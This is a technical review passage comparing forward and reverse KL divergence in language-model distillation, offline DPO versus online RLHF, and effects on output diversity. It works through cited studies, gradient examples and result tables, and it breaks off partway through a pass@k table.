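Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that the usual picture does not carry over to language models. The standard illustration fits one bell curve to a target with several peaks. In their view it relies on a student with a single peak and on continuous distributions, whereas a language model chooses from a discrete vocabulary and can give high probability to several tokens at once. They differentiate both divergences with respect to the student's softmax score for token j:

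- forward KL: π(j) − p(j)
- reverse KL: π(j) [log(π(j)/p(j)) − KL(π ‖ p)]

The gradients of forward and reverse KL are each zero for every token only when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. In toy runs from the same starting point, students trained with either divergence had matched the teacher after 200 epochs, whatever the shape of the teacher's distribution.

The two divergences differed in the order of learning. Forward KL first fitted the teacher's most probable tokens, the head of the distribution, while reverse KL first fitted the improbable ones, the tail. The gradients suggest why. Suppose the teacher gives a token probability 0.0001, the student gives it 0.01, and the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary is 0.5. The gradient is 0.0099 under forward KL and 0.041 under reverse KL, so reverse KL corrects this token about four times as strongly. If the two probabilities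 are swapped, so that the student produces the token too rarely, reverse KL's gradient is only about a twentieth of forward KL's. The tail-first order therefore applies to a student that starts out producing too many unlikely tokens.

The argument shows that the bell curve is a poor guide to language models, but the direction of the divergence can still matter. The two-token strings discussed earlier were also discrete, and the two directions still had different optima. Wu's toy student had a free score for every token, so it was not misspecified, and neither was the table that GX-Chen and colleagues used. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the equivalence requires enough capacity and exact optimisation, which distillation rarely has.

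Wu and colleagues also distilled GPT-2 from 1.5 billion parameters to 120 million, and LLaMA from 6.7 billion to 1.1 billion, using the same instruction dataset for forward and reverse KL. On three test sets for each pair, the differences in ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, ranged from 0.84 points in favour of forward KL to 1.71 in favour of reverse KL. Their own method gives more weight to forward KL where the student's error is mainly in the head, and to reverse KL where it is mainly in the tail. It scored highest of the distilled students in all six comparisons. This result fits their account of the order of learning, although ROUGE-L does not measure coverage.

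Which direction of KL works better can depend on the target. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, found that reverse KL outperformed forward KL at temperature 1, but forward KL consistently did better at higher temperatures, which flatten the teacher's distribution.

### Entropy follows the direction

Zucchet and Linderman built a toy model, in which all contexts share one weight matrix, to study students that cannot match their teachers. With few contexts, the student's entropy was close to the teacher's under both forward and reverse KL. With more contexts, the student's entropy was higher than the teacher's under forward KL and lower under reverse KL. When there were too many contexts or the teacher was too diffuse, it was higher under reverse KL as well.

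For forward KL the excess has an exact size. At an optimum, multiplying all the student's scores by a number slightly above 1 leaves the loss unchanged to first order. This implies that log π has the same average under the teacher as under the student. The student's average entropy therefore equals its cross-entropy with the teacher:

H(π) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π).

The same rule holds in the two-token example, where the target has entropy log 2, the best forward KL is log 2, and the fitted model has entropy log 4.

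They then tested both KL directions on both teacher and student text in real models, distilling Qwen3 teachers of three sizes into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for both sources of text. Training on student text gave slightly higher entropy than training on teacher text, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of KL direction. They ran each setting only once, but the pattern held for all three teachers. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL, not from on-policy sampling.

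### Accuracy depends more on the source

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured how often a model is unsure which token to write next. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher had an entropy of at least 1 at 18.5% of the tokens in its answers to competition problems, compared with 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL on its own text. Their method still trains the student on its own text with reverse KL, but adds a forward KL term wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.37 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, 2.39 for the 1.7-billion one and 5.05 for a 4-billion one.

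Both methods trained on text the student generated, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of KL direction because the two divergences were also estimated differently. Reverse KL was estimated from the single token the student sampled, while forward KL was summed over the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, which made it less noisy. Raising entropy alone did not work as well as adding forward KL. An entropy bonus kept the student's entropy about as high, but left the student further from the teacher at uncertain tokens and usually less accurate.

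Two of their ablations on the 1.7-billion-parameter student are more useful here. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Direction and text | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, mixed teacher and student text | 64.53 | 35.62 | 5.83 | 4.58 |
| Forward KL, student text only | 67.20 | 38.44 | 9.17 | 5.00 |
| Reverse KL, student text only | 67.76 | 39.06 | 8.33 | 6.25 |

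Moving to student text alone helped on all four benchmarks, by up to 3.3 points. Changing the KL direction helped on three and hurt on one, by 1.25 points at most. The source of the text seems to have mattered more than the direction for accuracy on these problems.

In *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose controlling entropy without forward KL. They split the reverse KL into a term that fits the teacher, −Σ π log p, and a term that rewards the student's entropy, −H(π). Ordinary reverse KL weights the two equally. If the weights are λ and 1 − λ instead, the optimal student distribution is proportional to pᵅ, where α = λ/(1 − λ). Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. When λ = ⅔, α is 2 and the optimal student gives them 0.94 and 0.06. When λ = ⅓, α is ½ and the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33.

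This changes the target but keeps the direction of the KL divergence the same. It also sharpens the target far more often than one would expect from a method described as preserving uncertainty. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 − H(p)/log V, where V is the vocabulary size. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, if the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, α is about 15 and the optimal student would give the first token a probability of 99.8%. The target is flatter than the teacher only where the teacher's entropy exceeds 5.4 nats. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that the student's entropy generally moved closer to the teacher's, so the trained students were probably far from that optimum.

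All their distilled students were trained on text the students had generated, and none used forward KL alone. Average ROUGE-L rose from 18.09 with plain reverse KL to 21.59 for GPT-2, from 23.96 to 25.70 for LLaMA and from 28.41 to 29.55 for Qwen3. Jin's method, which adds forward KL, scored lower than plain reverse KL for LLaMA and Qwen3, so its advantage in mathematics may not extend to following instructions.

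### Learning facts the student does not have

The largest reported effect of KL direction comes from self-distillation, in which the teacher and student are copies of the same model. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) include the correct response in the teacher's prompt but give the student only the question. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position of the correct response. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 400 questions about news from after its training cutoff, and separately on calls to software tools.

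| Training | News accuracy | Tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50% | 34.02% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 36.75% | 60.83% |
| Forward KL, correct responses | 38.00% | 66.30% |
| Reverse KL, correct responses | 11.00% | 55.67% |
| Forward KL, student's own responses | 10.25% | 55.67% |

The forward and reverse KL runs on correct responses used the same text, so the text can't explain the difference between them. Switching to the student's own text while keeping forward KL hurt performance about as much as switching from forward to reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop from switching text to what the student writes. A student model with no information about an event generates wrong answers about it, and the teacher's probabilities along a wrong answer are a poor guide to the right one.

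The gradients above explain why reverse KL was slow even on correct text. In the next table, the student strongly prefers one wrong answer, and the last two columns show how strongly each KL direction initially pushes the token's score up or down.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong answer | 0.900 | 0.05 | −0.850 | −0.205 |
| Second wrong answer | 0.099 | 0.05 | −0.049 | +0.196 |
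| Correct answer | 0.001 | 0.90 | +0.899 | +0.009 |

Reverse KL scales the gradient on each answer's logit by the student's probability for that answer, so the correct answer gets about a hundredth of the gradient it gets under forward KL. At first, most of the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to the other wrong answer. With unlimited training, the student would match the teacher under either direction, but these runs lasted four epochs. *ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues) describes the same asymmetry.

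*UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents, where reverse KL can discourage a bad action without supplying a better one. At uncertain steps, the method executes the teacher's action and trains the student on it with forward KL. This improved the score on a simulated shopping task by up to 15.8% over standard on-policy distillation. The method changes both the KL direction and the source of the actions, and some of the gain probably comes from using the teacher's actions. In a preliminary test without training, a single well-timed teacher action raised success on simulated household tasks from about 14% to 26%.

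The 27-point gap on news is large, but it comes from one model, apparently with one run per direction and with settings chosen for forward KL. The target also changed during training, because Zhu's teacher is a slowly updated average of the student. The two runs therefore began with the same teacher and ended with different ones. In a self-distillation experiment on chemistry questions, Zucchet and Linderman saw entropy collapse under reverse KL, because each loss of entropy in the student passed to the next teacher. Forward KL still reached 34.25% on news with a frozen teacher, but Zhu and colleagues did not report a reverse-KL run under that condition.

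### From teachers to human demonstrations

None of the three explanations accounts for all of these results. Direction best explains the difference in entropy, and the source of the text best explains Jin's accuracy figures. On new facts, changing either the direction or the source removed most of the gain. The target had a smaller effect in Zhu's experiments, where replacing the single demonstrated token with the teacher's probabilities added 1.25 points on news and 5.47 on tool use. But changing the temperature was enough to reverse the ranking of the two directions.

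The results only partly apply to RL. Computing the reward-tilted policy's next-token probabilities requires a sum over every possible continuation, so RL has to estimate from samples what distillation can compute exactly. Noise may therefore matter more in RL.

The findings about forward KL are the ones that carry over best to human demonstrations, because the entropy identity needs only samples from the target. The identity predicts that a converged model's entropy equals its supervised loss on the training data. Zucchet and Linderman found that this held closely for OLMo 2 models after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, in each case on the data the model had last trained on. A supervised model that fits its demonstrators imperfectly should therefore be more varied than they are, on average over that data.

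The reverse-KL findings can't be applied directly in the same way, because the demonstrators' probabilities are unknown. Self-distillation avoids this problem by replacing the human distribution with the model's own. At tool-use tokens where Zhu's teacher was uncertain, it gave the demonstrated token an average probability of 0.55, even with the full demonstration in its prompt. Most of the remaining probability went to words the model tends to use, which may not be the words other demonstrators would have chosen.

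## Offline DPO and online RLHF

DPO is offline because it trains only on responses that people compared before training began. Standard RLHF is online because the policy generates new responses during training, which are scored by a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. With a reverse-KL penalty of strength β, both methods have the same optimum in theory, the reward-tilted policy, but online training often produces better models. The difference could come from the direction of the KL, the source of the samples, or the conditions for a shared optimum not holding in practice.

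### When the two are equivalent

DPO's loss depends only on the difference in implied reward, β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], between two compared responses. Minimising the loss gives the reward-tilted policy if three conditions hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, break this condition.
- The comparisons cover every response the policy could produce, directly or through a chain of other comparisons, with enough data to estimate each difference in reward.
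- The model can represent the reward-tilted policy, and training reaches the minimum.

Under the first two conditions, a sufficiently flexible reward model also recovers the true reward up to a constant. The constant cancels in the reward-tilted policy, so RLHF yields the same policy.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that the coverage condition is strong. The usual claim of equivalence assumes that DPO's implied reward is correct for every response. Supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the dataset, so the reward can still be far off for a rare response.

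Finite data also weakens the role of β in DPO. If the dataset compares each pair of responses only once, the preferred response has an observed win rate of 100%, and the Bradley–Terry model fits this best with an infinite difference in reward. For any β, the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. A reward model has the same problem, but developers commonly clip or normalise its scores before RL, and β then limits how far the policy can move.

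### A response that nobody compared

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and people compare only the first two, preferring the first 70.6% of the time (odds of 2.4 to 1). With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that makes the first response three times as likely as the second, because the reference odds are 1.25 and 1.25 × 2.4 = 3. The third response can have any probability below 1.

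| Policy | DPO loss | Implied reward of third response minus first | Reverse KL to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.606 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.06, 0.02, 0.92 | 0.606 | 4.34 | 1.85 |
| 0.67, 0.22, 0.11 | 0.606 | −0.22 | 0.07 |

The second policy gives a response nobody has judged in 92% of cases, and the loss does not penalise it for this. Although the derivation of DPO starts from a reverse-KL penalty, the final loss constrains the policy only on responses in the dataset.

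RLHF has no comparisons of the third response either, so the reward it assigns to that response is an extrapolation. But a developer can bound the rewards. If they must all lie between −1 and 1, RLHF can give the third response a probability of at most 0.32, and the reverse KL to the reference can't exceed 0.23. The KL penalty also applies when the policy samples the third response after making it more likely than it is under the reference.

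Neither method has evidence of whether the third response is good. If it is excellent, the policy that gives it 92% of the time may be the best of the three. Online RLHF is more cautious, which helps when unfamiliar responses tend to be bad.

In a real model, the probabilities DPO gives to responses outside the data depend on how responses share weights. Song and colleagues describe a small model in which the second of three responses has features halfway between those of the first and third, and all three start with probability 1/3. If people prefer the second to the first, DPO moves the weights towards the third response's features. One such step changes the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the preferred response becomes less probable and the third, which is outside the data, becomes more probable. This is useful if the third response really is the best, but harmful if the features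 are misleading.

### The direction of the fit

In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute DPO's weakness to the direction of its KL divergence. They generalise the DPO loss from pairs to K responses sampled from the supervised model, which serves as the reference policy. A reward model sets the target proportions for these responses. As K grows, the gradient of this loss approaches that of the forward KL from the reward-tilted policy to the model being trained. Han and colleagues prove a similar limit for the f-divergence family.

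Ji and colleagues' method, EXO, uses the same samples and target proportions but reverses the KL. With large K, its gradient matches that of penalised RL. Ji and colleagues argue that the direction matters because an ordinary language model can't represent every reward-tilted policy, and they cite a proof based on computational complexity. The proof shows that the model can't represent some targets, but not how far a typical model is from its target.

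They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. The table's last two columns give the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary, first to the supervised model's and then to the summary people had chosen in the dataset.

| Method | Training responses | Fit | Against supervised model | Against chosen summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Human-compared pairs | Forward KL | 57.0 | 30.5 |
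| EXO | Human-compared pairs | Reverse KL | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| DPO with reward model | Supervised model's samples | Forward KL | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| EXO with reward model | Supervised model's samples | Reverse KL | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| PPO | Current model's samples | Reverse KL | 77.0 | 52.0 |

The two rows for training on the supervised model's samples with a reward model are good evidence for the direction account, because both use the same reward model and the same source of responses. Changing the direction of the KL divergence raised the score against the supervised model by 18.5 points. The version of EXO trained on pairs of responses compared by humans also beat PPO, without using any on-policy samples.

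The two rows for human-compared pairs give weaker evidence. The methods' targets also differ for these pairs: DPO's is that the preferred response always wins, while EXO's must be slightly below certainty. EXO also responds less strongly to badly misranked pairs. If its target is 99.9% and the model gives the preferred response a 1% chance of winning, EXO pushes the pair's reward gap only about a ninth as hard as DPO does. At a 50% chance, EXO pushes about 3.5 times as hard as DPO. EXO may therefore be less sensitive to mistaken labels, which would raise its win rate whether or not it concentrated on fewer kinds of summary.

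Ji and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for EXO and DPO in these comparisons, but win rates don't measure how far each model moved from the reference. In a separate test on film reviews, they plotted reward against reverse KL, and EXO reached a higher reward at the same KL. The forward-KL version with a reward model got worse when K rose from 4 to 8, which they attribute to forward KL spreading probability too widely. For one prompt, they found that DPO gave too much probability to responses the supervised model rarely wrote, while EXO matched the target better among responses it wrote often.

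### Online samples as a restraint

Song and colleagues make the coverage problem more precise with an example that has three possible responses. The reference policy never produces the third, and the DPO policy's implied reward is slightly too low for the other two, so the probability missing from those two must go to the third. If β is 0.1 and the implied reward is 0.01 too low, the DPO policy produces the third response about 9.5% of the time, and the reverse KL is infinite. A real language model gives every string some probability, so its KL would be finite but could still be very large.

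DPO's guarantee provably depends on global coverage, which means that, for some constant C, no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference does. The bound on DPO's shortfall in penalised reward is proportional to C times the square root of the reward error. For RLHF, the corresponding constant covers only policies whose reverse KL to the reference is at most 2R/β, where the learned rewards lie between −R and R. This constant can be much smaller than C, but it can also be large, because a policy with a modest KL can still make a rare response many times more probable than the reference does.

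The theorem does not isolate the effect of online samples, because the reward model in online RLHF is bounded while DPO's implied reward is unbounded. Song and colleagues note that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give the third response an unlimited score.

Their experiment comes closer to isolating it. HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the human comparisons but adds a reverse-KL penalty, estimated from responses the current model generates. Nobody labels these responses, and no reward model scores them. In the three-response example, a very small penalty would select the policy in the last row of the first table, which is closest to the reference among those with the lowest DPO loss.

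| Pythia model, summarisation | Win rate | Reverse KL to reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's code uses the correct reverse-KL gradient, so it applies the penalty given in the formula. HyPO's gains show that part of DPO's problem is drift on responses outside the dataset, but they don't show that preventing this drift requires a reverse KL, because HyPO adds the penalty and online samples together. Several other groups add to DPO a forward KL, which needs only samples from the reference model, but Song and colleagues did not compare HyPO with those methods. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO in comparable published results.

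### The same loss on different samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) varied the source of the responses while keeping the loss formula the same. It used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which resembles DPO but trains the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed margin, so the gap does not grow without limit. The offline runs used existing pairs, while the online runs used pairs generated by the current model and labelled by a preference model trained on the existing pairs. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model scored the results in place of human judges.

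Online training had a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and generally a higher win rate at the same KL from the starting model. Poor tuning of the offline runs is an unlikely explanation, because Tang and colleagues tried several settings for them and only one for the online runs. They then tested other possible causes:

- **Range of responses.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained offline on the result. This helped little, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations, where it nearly closed the gap. Slight shuffling did no harm.
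- **Quality of responses.** Offline training on pairs written by the final online model improved only slightly on the starting model, although that final model wrote very good responses.
- **Accuracy as a judge.** Offline models were better than online ones at picking the winner in the original pairs, but wrote worse responses.
- **Model size.** The gap remained as policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, although it narrowed. Offline training on shuffled online data gained more from size on two of three tasks.

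Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Such pairs are on-policy when training begins, so this supports the sampling account. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is central to the gap.

The shuffling result doesn't refute Song and colleagues' coverage argument. The shuffled data includes all the responses from the online run, but training on it does not constrain the new model on other responses, which the model may start to produce as it drifts.

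Nor does the IPO comparison rule out an effect of KL direction. Let m be the fixed margin and w(y) the probability that response y beats a fresh sample from the current model. When the pairs come from the current model, the IPO gradient is proportional to

∇KL(π ‖ π₀) − 2m Σ π(y) w(y) ∇log π(y).

A gradient descent step using this gradient is a step of RL with a reverse-KL penalty, where w(y) is the reward and β is 1/(2m). With pairs from a fixed dataset, the same loss generally has a different gradient. The online runs therefore had a reverse-KL penalty as well as on-policy samples, although the loss formula did not change.

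Tang and colleagues also tried an ordinary supervised loss on the better of two responses. Online training still did better than offline training on most datasets, but with this loss, offline training on the shuffled data matched it. The range of responses therefore seems to matter more for this loss than the order in which they are used in training.

### On-policy samples and negative gradients

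Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied on-policy sampling separately from the negative gradient, the part of an update that makes a poor response less probable. To study sampling, they varied how many responses the model generated at a time, while keeping the number used in each update constant. Generating more at a time meant more updates used responses from an outdated model. To study the negative gradient, they compared DPO with supervised training on the preferred responses, both on fixed data.

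Three artificial tasks differed in where the good responses lay. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher samples helped PPO, and DPO beat supervised training. Both effects also appeared when the researchers shortened most responses in the comparison data, so that it no longer resembled the model's output. When the reward favoured answers of average length, neither fresher samples nor the choice of DPO over supervised training made much difference. DPO with on-policy pairs did best in the first two tasks, so the benefits of fresh samples and negative gradients appear to combine.

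The negative gradient did not always make preferred responses more probable. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO lowered the probability of both responses in a pair, as in Song and colleagues' example with shared features. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the pairs used to train Mistral were easier to separate because the responses often came from models of different ability.

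They describe both on-policy sampling and negative gradients as "mode-seeking". For on-policy RL, the term refers to the reverse KL. They acknowledge that the DPO loss is not a reverse KL, and base the term on a proof that suitable negative examples make the gap between preferred and rejected responses grow faster than it does in supervised training. This proof concerns speed on particular pairs and shows little about which responses the final model can still produce.

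Ji and colleagues call DPO "mean-seeking", meaning it spreads probability between the target's modes, because its generalised form minimises a forward KL. The two descriptions are compatible because Ji and colleagues describe which distribution the loss fits, while Tajwar and colleagues describe how quickly an update moves probability. But using a single label for both makes it harder to test whether KL direction explains the results.

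### Learning to judge before learning to write

An explicit reward model may help even without fresh samples. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, adding a reward model to DPO raised its win rate against the supervised model from 57% to 70%, although the policy still trained on the supervised model's responses. Tang and colleagues also found that preference models were better at judging responses than policies of the same size.

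*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) proposes an explanation for why online training can improve on fitting the original comparisons directly, even though new samples from a model contain no new information about what people prefer. The paper argues that in many tasks, checking a response is easier than generating a good one. A simple reward model can then be learned from relatively few comparisons, and RL searches only among policies that are optimal for such simple rewards. DPO has to search a much larger set of policies using the same data.

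If this account is right, the online advantage should shrink when judging a response is as hard as writing one. On-policy samples also serve here to teach the policy what the reward model has already learned, which differs from their role in explanations of forgetting.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi et al., 2025) shows that with unlimited data, RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified, meaning unable to represent the truth. For limited data, the paper constructs a case with a sparse reward, which depends on only a few features, where RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. Misspecification also matters in this account, but because it affects what each model can learn from comparisons, whichever direction of KL the policy then minimises.

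### How far offline training can close the gap

Ji and colleagues' results are the strongest case here for offline methods. With a reward model and samples from the supervised model, EXO won 88.5% of comparisons against that model, compared with 83.5% for choosing the best of 128 samples and 77.0% for PPO. Tajwar and colleagues' average-length task and Tang and colleagues' chatbot data suggest that offline training can also be enough when good responses are close to what the dataset and starting model already contain.

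Theory supports this under a suitable coverage condition. Wu and colleagues' 2026 paper on f-divergence penalties cites an offline result for KL-penalised learning in which the shortfall from the optimal policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples. This result requires the data to cover the optimal policy, which is a much weaker condition than covering every possible policy. Their second online algorithm, which chooses responses according to how sensitive the optimal policy is to reward errors, achieves the same rate over T rounds. However, the analysis that Song and colleagues cite for the weaker coverage condition uses explicit pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of uncertain responses and is hard to compute for language models. Chi-squared preference optimisation builds in similar caution through its penalty.

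Developers can also train semi-online, generating responses with a copy of the model that they update only occasionally. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO on mathematics and instruction following. Semi-online and online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and all three did much better than offline DPO. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling is harmless. Samples apparently need to be recent but don't have to come from the exact model being updated.

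### Separating direction from sampling

The missing experiment would use one starting model, one fixed reward model and one β, so that every run had the same reward-tilted target. It would then vary KL direction and sample source independently. Ji and colleagues' summarisation results fill three of the four cells, shown here with win rates against the supervised model:

| | Samples from the supervised model | Samples from the current model |
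|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | DPO with reward model: 70.0% | Not tested |
| Reverse KL | EXO with reward model: 88.5% | PPO: 77.0% |

In these results, KL direction appears to matter more than sampling, and on-policy samples appear to hurt performance. But PPO also differs from EXO in its optimiser and its learned value function, so the comparison along the bottom row does not isolate the effect of sampling. f-DPG could fill the right-hand column, but Go and colleagues did not include matching runs on fixed samples.

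Weighting each sample by πᵦ(y)/b(y) for forward KL, or by π(y)/b(y) for reverse KL, would keep the KL direction fixed when the source b of the samples changes. All four runs should score the same number of responses and be tuned equally thoroughly, and their results should be compared at equal KL from the starting model. A separate judge should score the responses, because the reward model used in training would give inflated scores to any run that exploited its errors.

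If the forward and reverse KL runs still differed when trained on the same samples, the direction of the KL divergence would explain the difference, at least for that model and amount of training. If the results changed mainly when the samples came from the current model, the advantage of online RLHF would come from its sampling.

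## Output diversity

Fine-tuned models often give less varied output than the models they started from, and people commonly blame reverse KL because it is mode-seeking. But researchers measure diversity in several ways, which can give conflicting results. Some of the diversity is also lost during supervised fine-tuning, which is supposed to be mode-covering.

### What the measures capture

Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. It does not distinguish variety in wording from variety in content, so a model that alternates between "big" and "large" but always recommends the same book can have high token entropy.

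Researchers measure the variety among answers to one prompt by drawing several samples and comparing them. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and their colleagues used three metrics: the number of distinct word sequences, the distance between sentence embeddings, and whether the answers contradict or imply one another. They also applied these metrics to answers to different prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt can still give varied answers across prompts.

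Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If training changes a model's success rates on two problems from 50% and 2% to 95% and zero, pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, while pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%. At large k, pass@k therefore measures how many problems the model can still solve. It doesn't measure how varied the solutions are, since a model that always writes the same correct proof for each problem has a perfect pass@k.

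A fall in entropy can also be harmless. In the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and its entropy is 0.898. Removing the wrong answer, C, lowers the entropy to 0.637 but keeps the correct answers, A and B, in the same 2:1 ratio.

### Which stage loses variety

Kirk, Mediratta and their colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to new kinds of input, but its output was much less varied. Their baseline was the supervised model, so the comparison does not show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

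In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) followed a series of models through each stage of a controlled training pipeline. They found that supervised and reward-based training had different effects on token-level variety and on the variety of whole outputs. Researchers who use only one measure can therefore attribute a loss of diversity to the wrong stage.

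In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted differences in meaning only among outputs that met a quality threshold. Models trained with DPO or RL varied less in wording and syntax than base and supervised models, but they scored higher on this measure because more of their outputs met the threshold. For example, if a base model gives 20 different answers, 4 of them usable, and an RL model gives 10, 8 of them usable, the RL model has half the total variety but twice the usable variety.

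Simulating a population is a harder test, because the answers should differ as much as people's do. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes experiments that used temperature and prompts to make models imitate different individuals. On tasks that included matching words with colours, the simulated individuals varied less in models trained with human or AI feedback than in models without that training.

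*The Price of Format* (2025) links reduced output diversity to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Instruction-tuned models wrote more varied stories and free-form text with little or no template, and raising the temperature did not remove the effect. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the template to a base model without it therefore measures the combined effect of training and format.

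### Why supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model

Minimizing forward KL trains the model to cover the demonstrations, which may be much less varied than the base model's output. Suppose a base model writes ten kinds of joke equally often, and the demonstrations contain three of them equally often. A model that fits the demonstrations perfectly has a forward KL of zero, but its entropy over kinds of joke falls from the base model's 2.30 nats to 1.10. This is consistent with the entropy identity from the discussion of distillation, which implies that a converged model is on average at least as varied as its training data, but not that it is as varied as the base model.

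A second cause is having only one response per prompt, which hides any disagreement between demonstrators. Early in training, a model mostly learns patterns shared by similar prompts, which can approximate the variety among demonstrators. After repeated passes, it can memorise the individual responses. In the earlier example, where demonstrators write A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a model can get below a loss of 0.611 only by learning which prompt went with which answer. A training loss below that level and a rising loss on held-out prompts would indicate overfitting. The model may then be too certain on new prompts as well.

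These causes need different remedies. Training on more responses per prompt or stopping earlier would reduce overfitting, but the model's outputs would still become narrow if all the responses came from the same narrow source.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) changes the loss instead. Its method, GEM, combines a reverse KL with an entropy bonus. If d is the distribution of demonstrations, it maximises

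−KL(π ‖ d) + γ H(π) = Σ π(y) log d(y) + (1 + γ) H(π).

For a model that can represent any distribution, the optimum is proportional to d(y)^(1/(1 + γ)), which is flatter than the data. With γ = 1, if the demonstrations are split 80% to 20% between two outputs, the optimum is split 67% to 33%.

The demonstrators' probabilities are unknown, so GEM can't compute this objective directly. It introduces a second distribution q, proportional to π^(1 + γ), where π is the model's own next-token distribution. In the simplest version, the gradient on the demonstrated token's score is q − 1, compared with π − 1 in the ordinary loss. If the model chooses between two tokens and gives the demonstrated one a probability of 0.9, q is 0.988 when γ = 1, so the push towards certainty is about an eighth as strong.

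GEM reportedly produces more varied output than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, although it minimizes reverse KL, which is supposedly mode-seeking. Its entropy bonus explains this better than the KL direction does. The bonus flattens the target distribution, and forward KL to the same flattened target would have the same optimum in a flexible model. When a prompt has only one demonstration, however, flattening leaves the target unchanged, because that response already has probability 1. Any benefit in that case must come from weaker updates as the model's probability for the response approaches 1.

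### Pass@k after RL with verifiable rewards

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL gives models reasoning ability beyond their base model. Their paper drew attention to the trade-off mentioned earlier, in which RL improves success on a single attempt but often not over many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, interpreted this result as a sign that RL may mostly make known solutions more likely.

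One reply is that a correct answer at large k may be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 uniform guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore also checks the reasoning, and finds that when it does, RL's advantage persists at larger k. Another reply is that the RL runs were too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025) trains for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reports success on problems that the base model fails regardless of the number of attempts.

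The results also depend on the starting model. The first four rows below come from Li and colleagues and the last two from Yao and colleagues. All the RL runs used GRPO without a KL penalty.

| Starting model and test | Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BIRD database queries | Pass@16 | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Spider database queries | Pass@16 | 93.2% | 80.6% |
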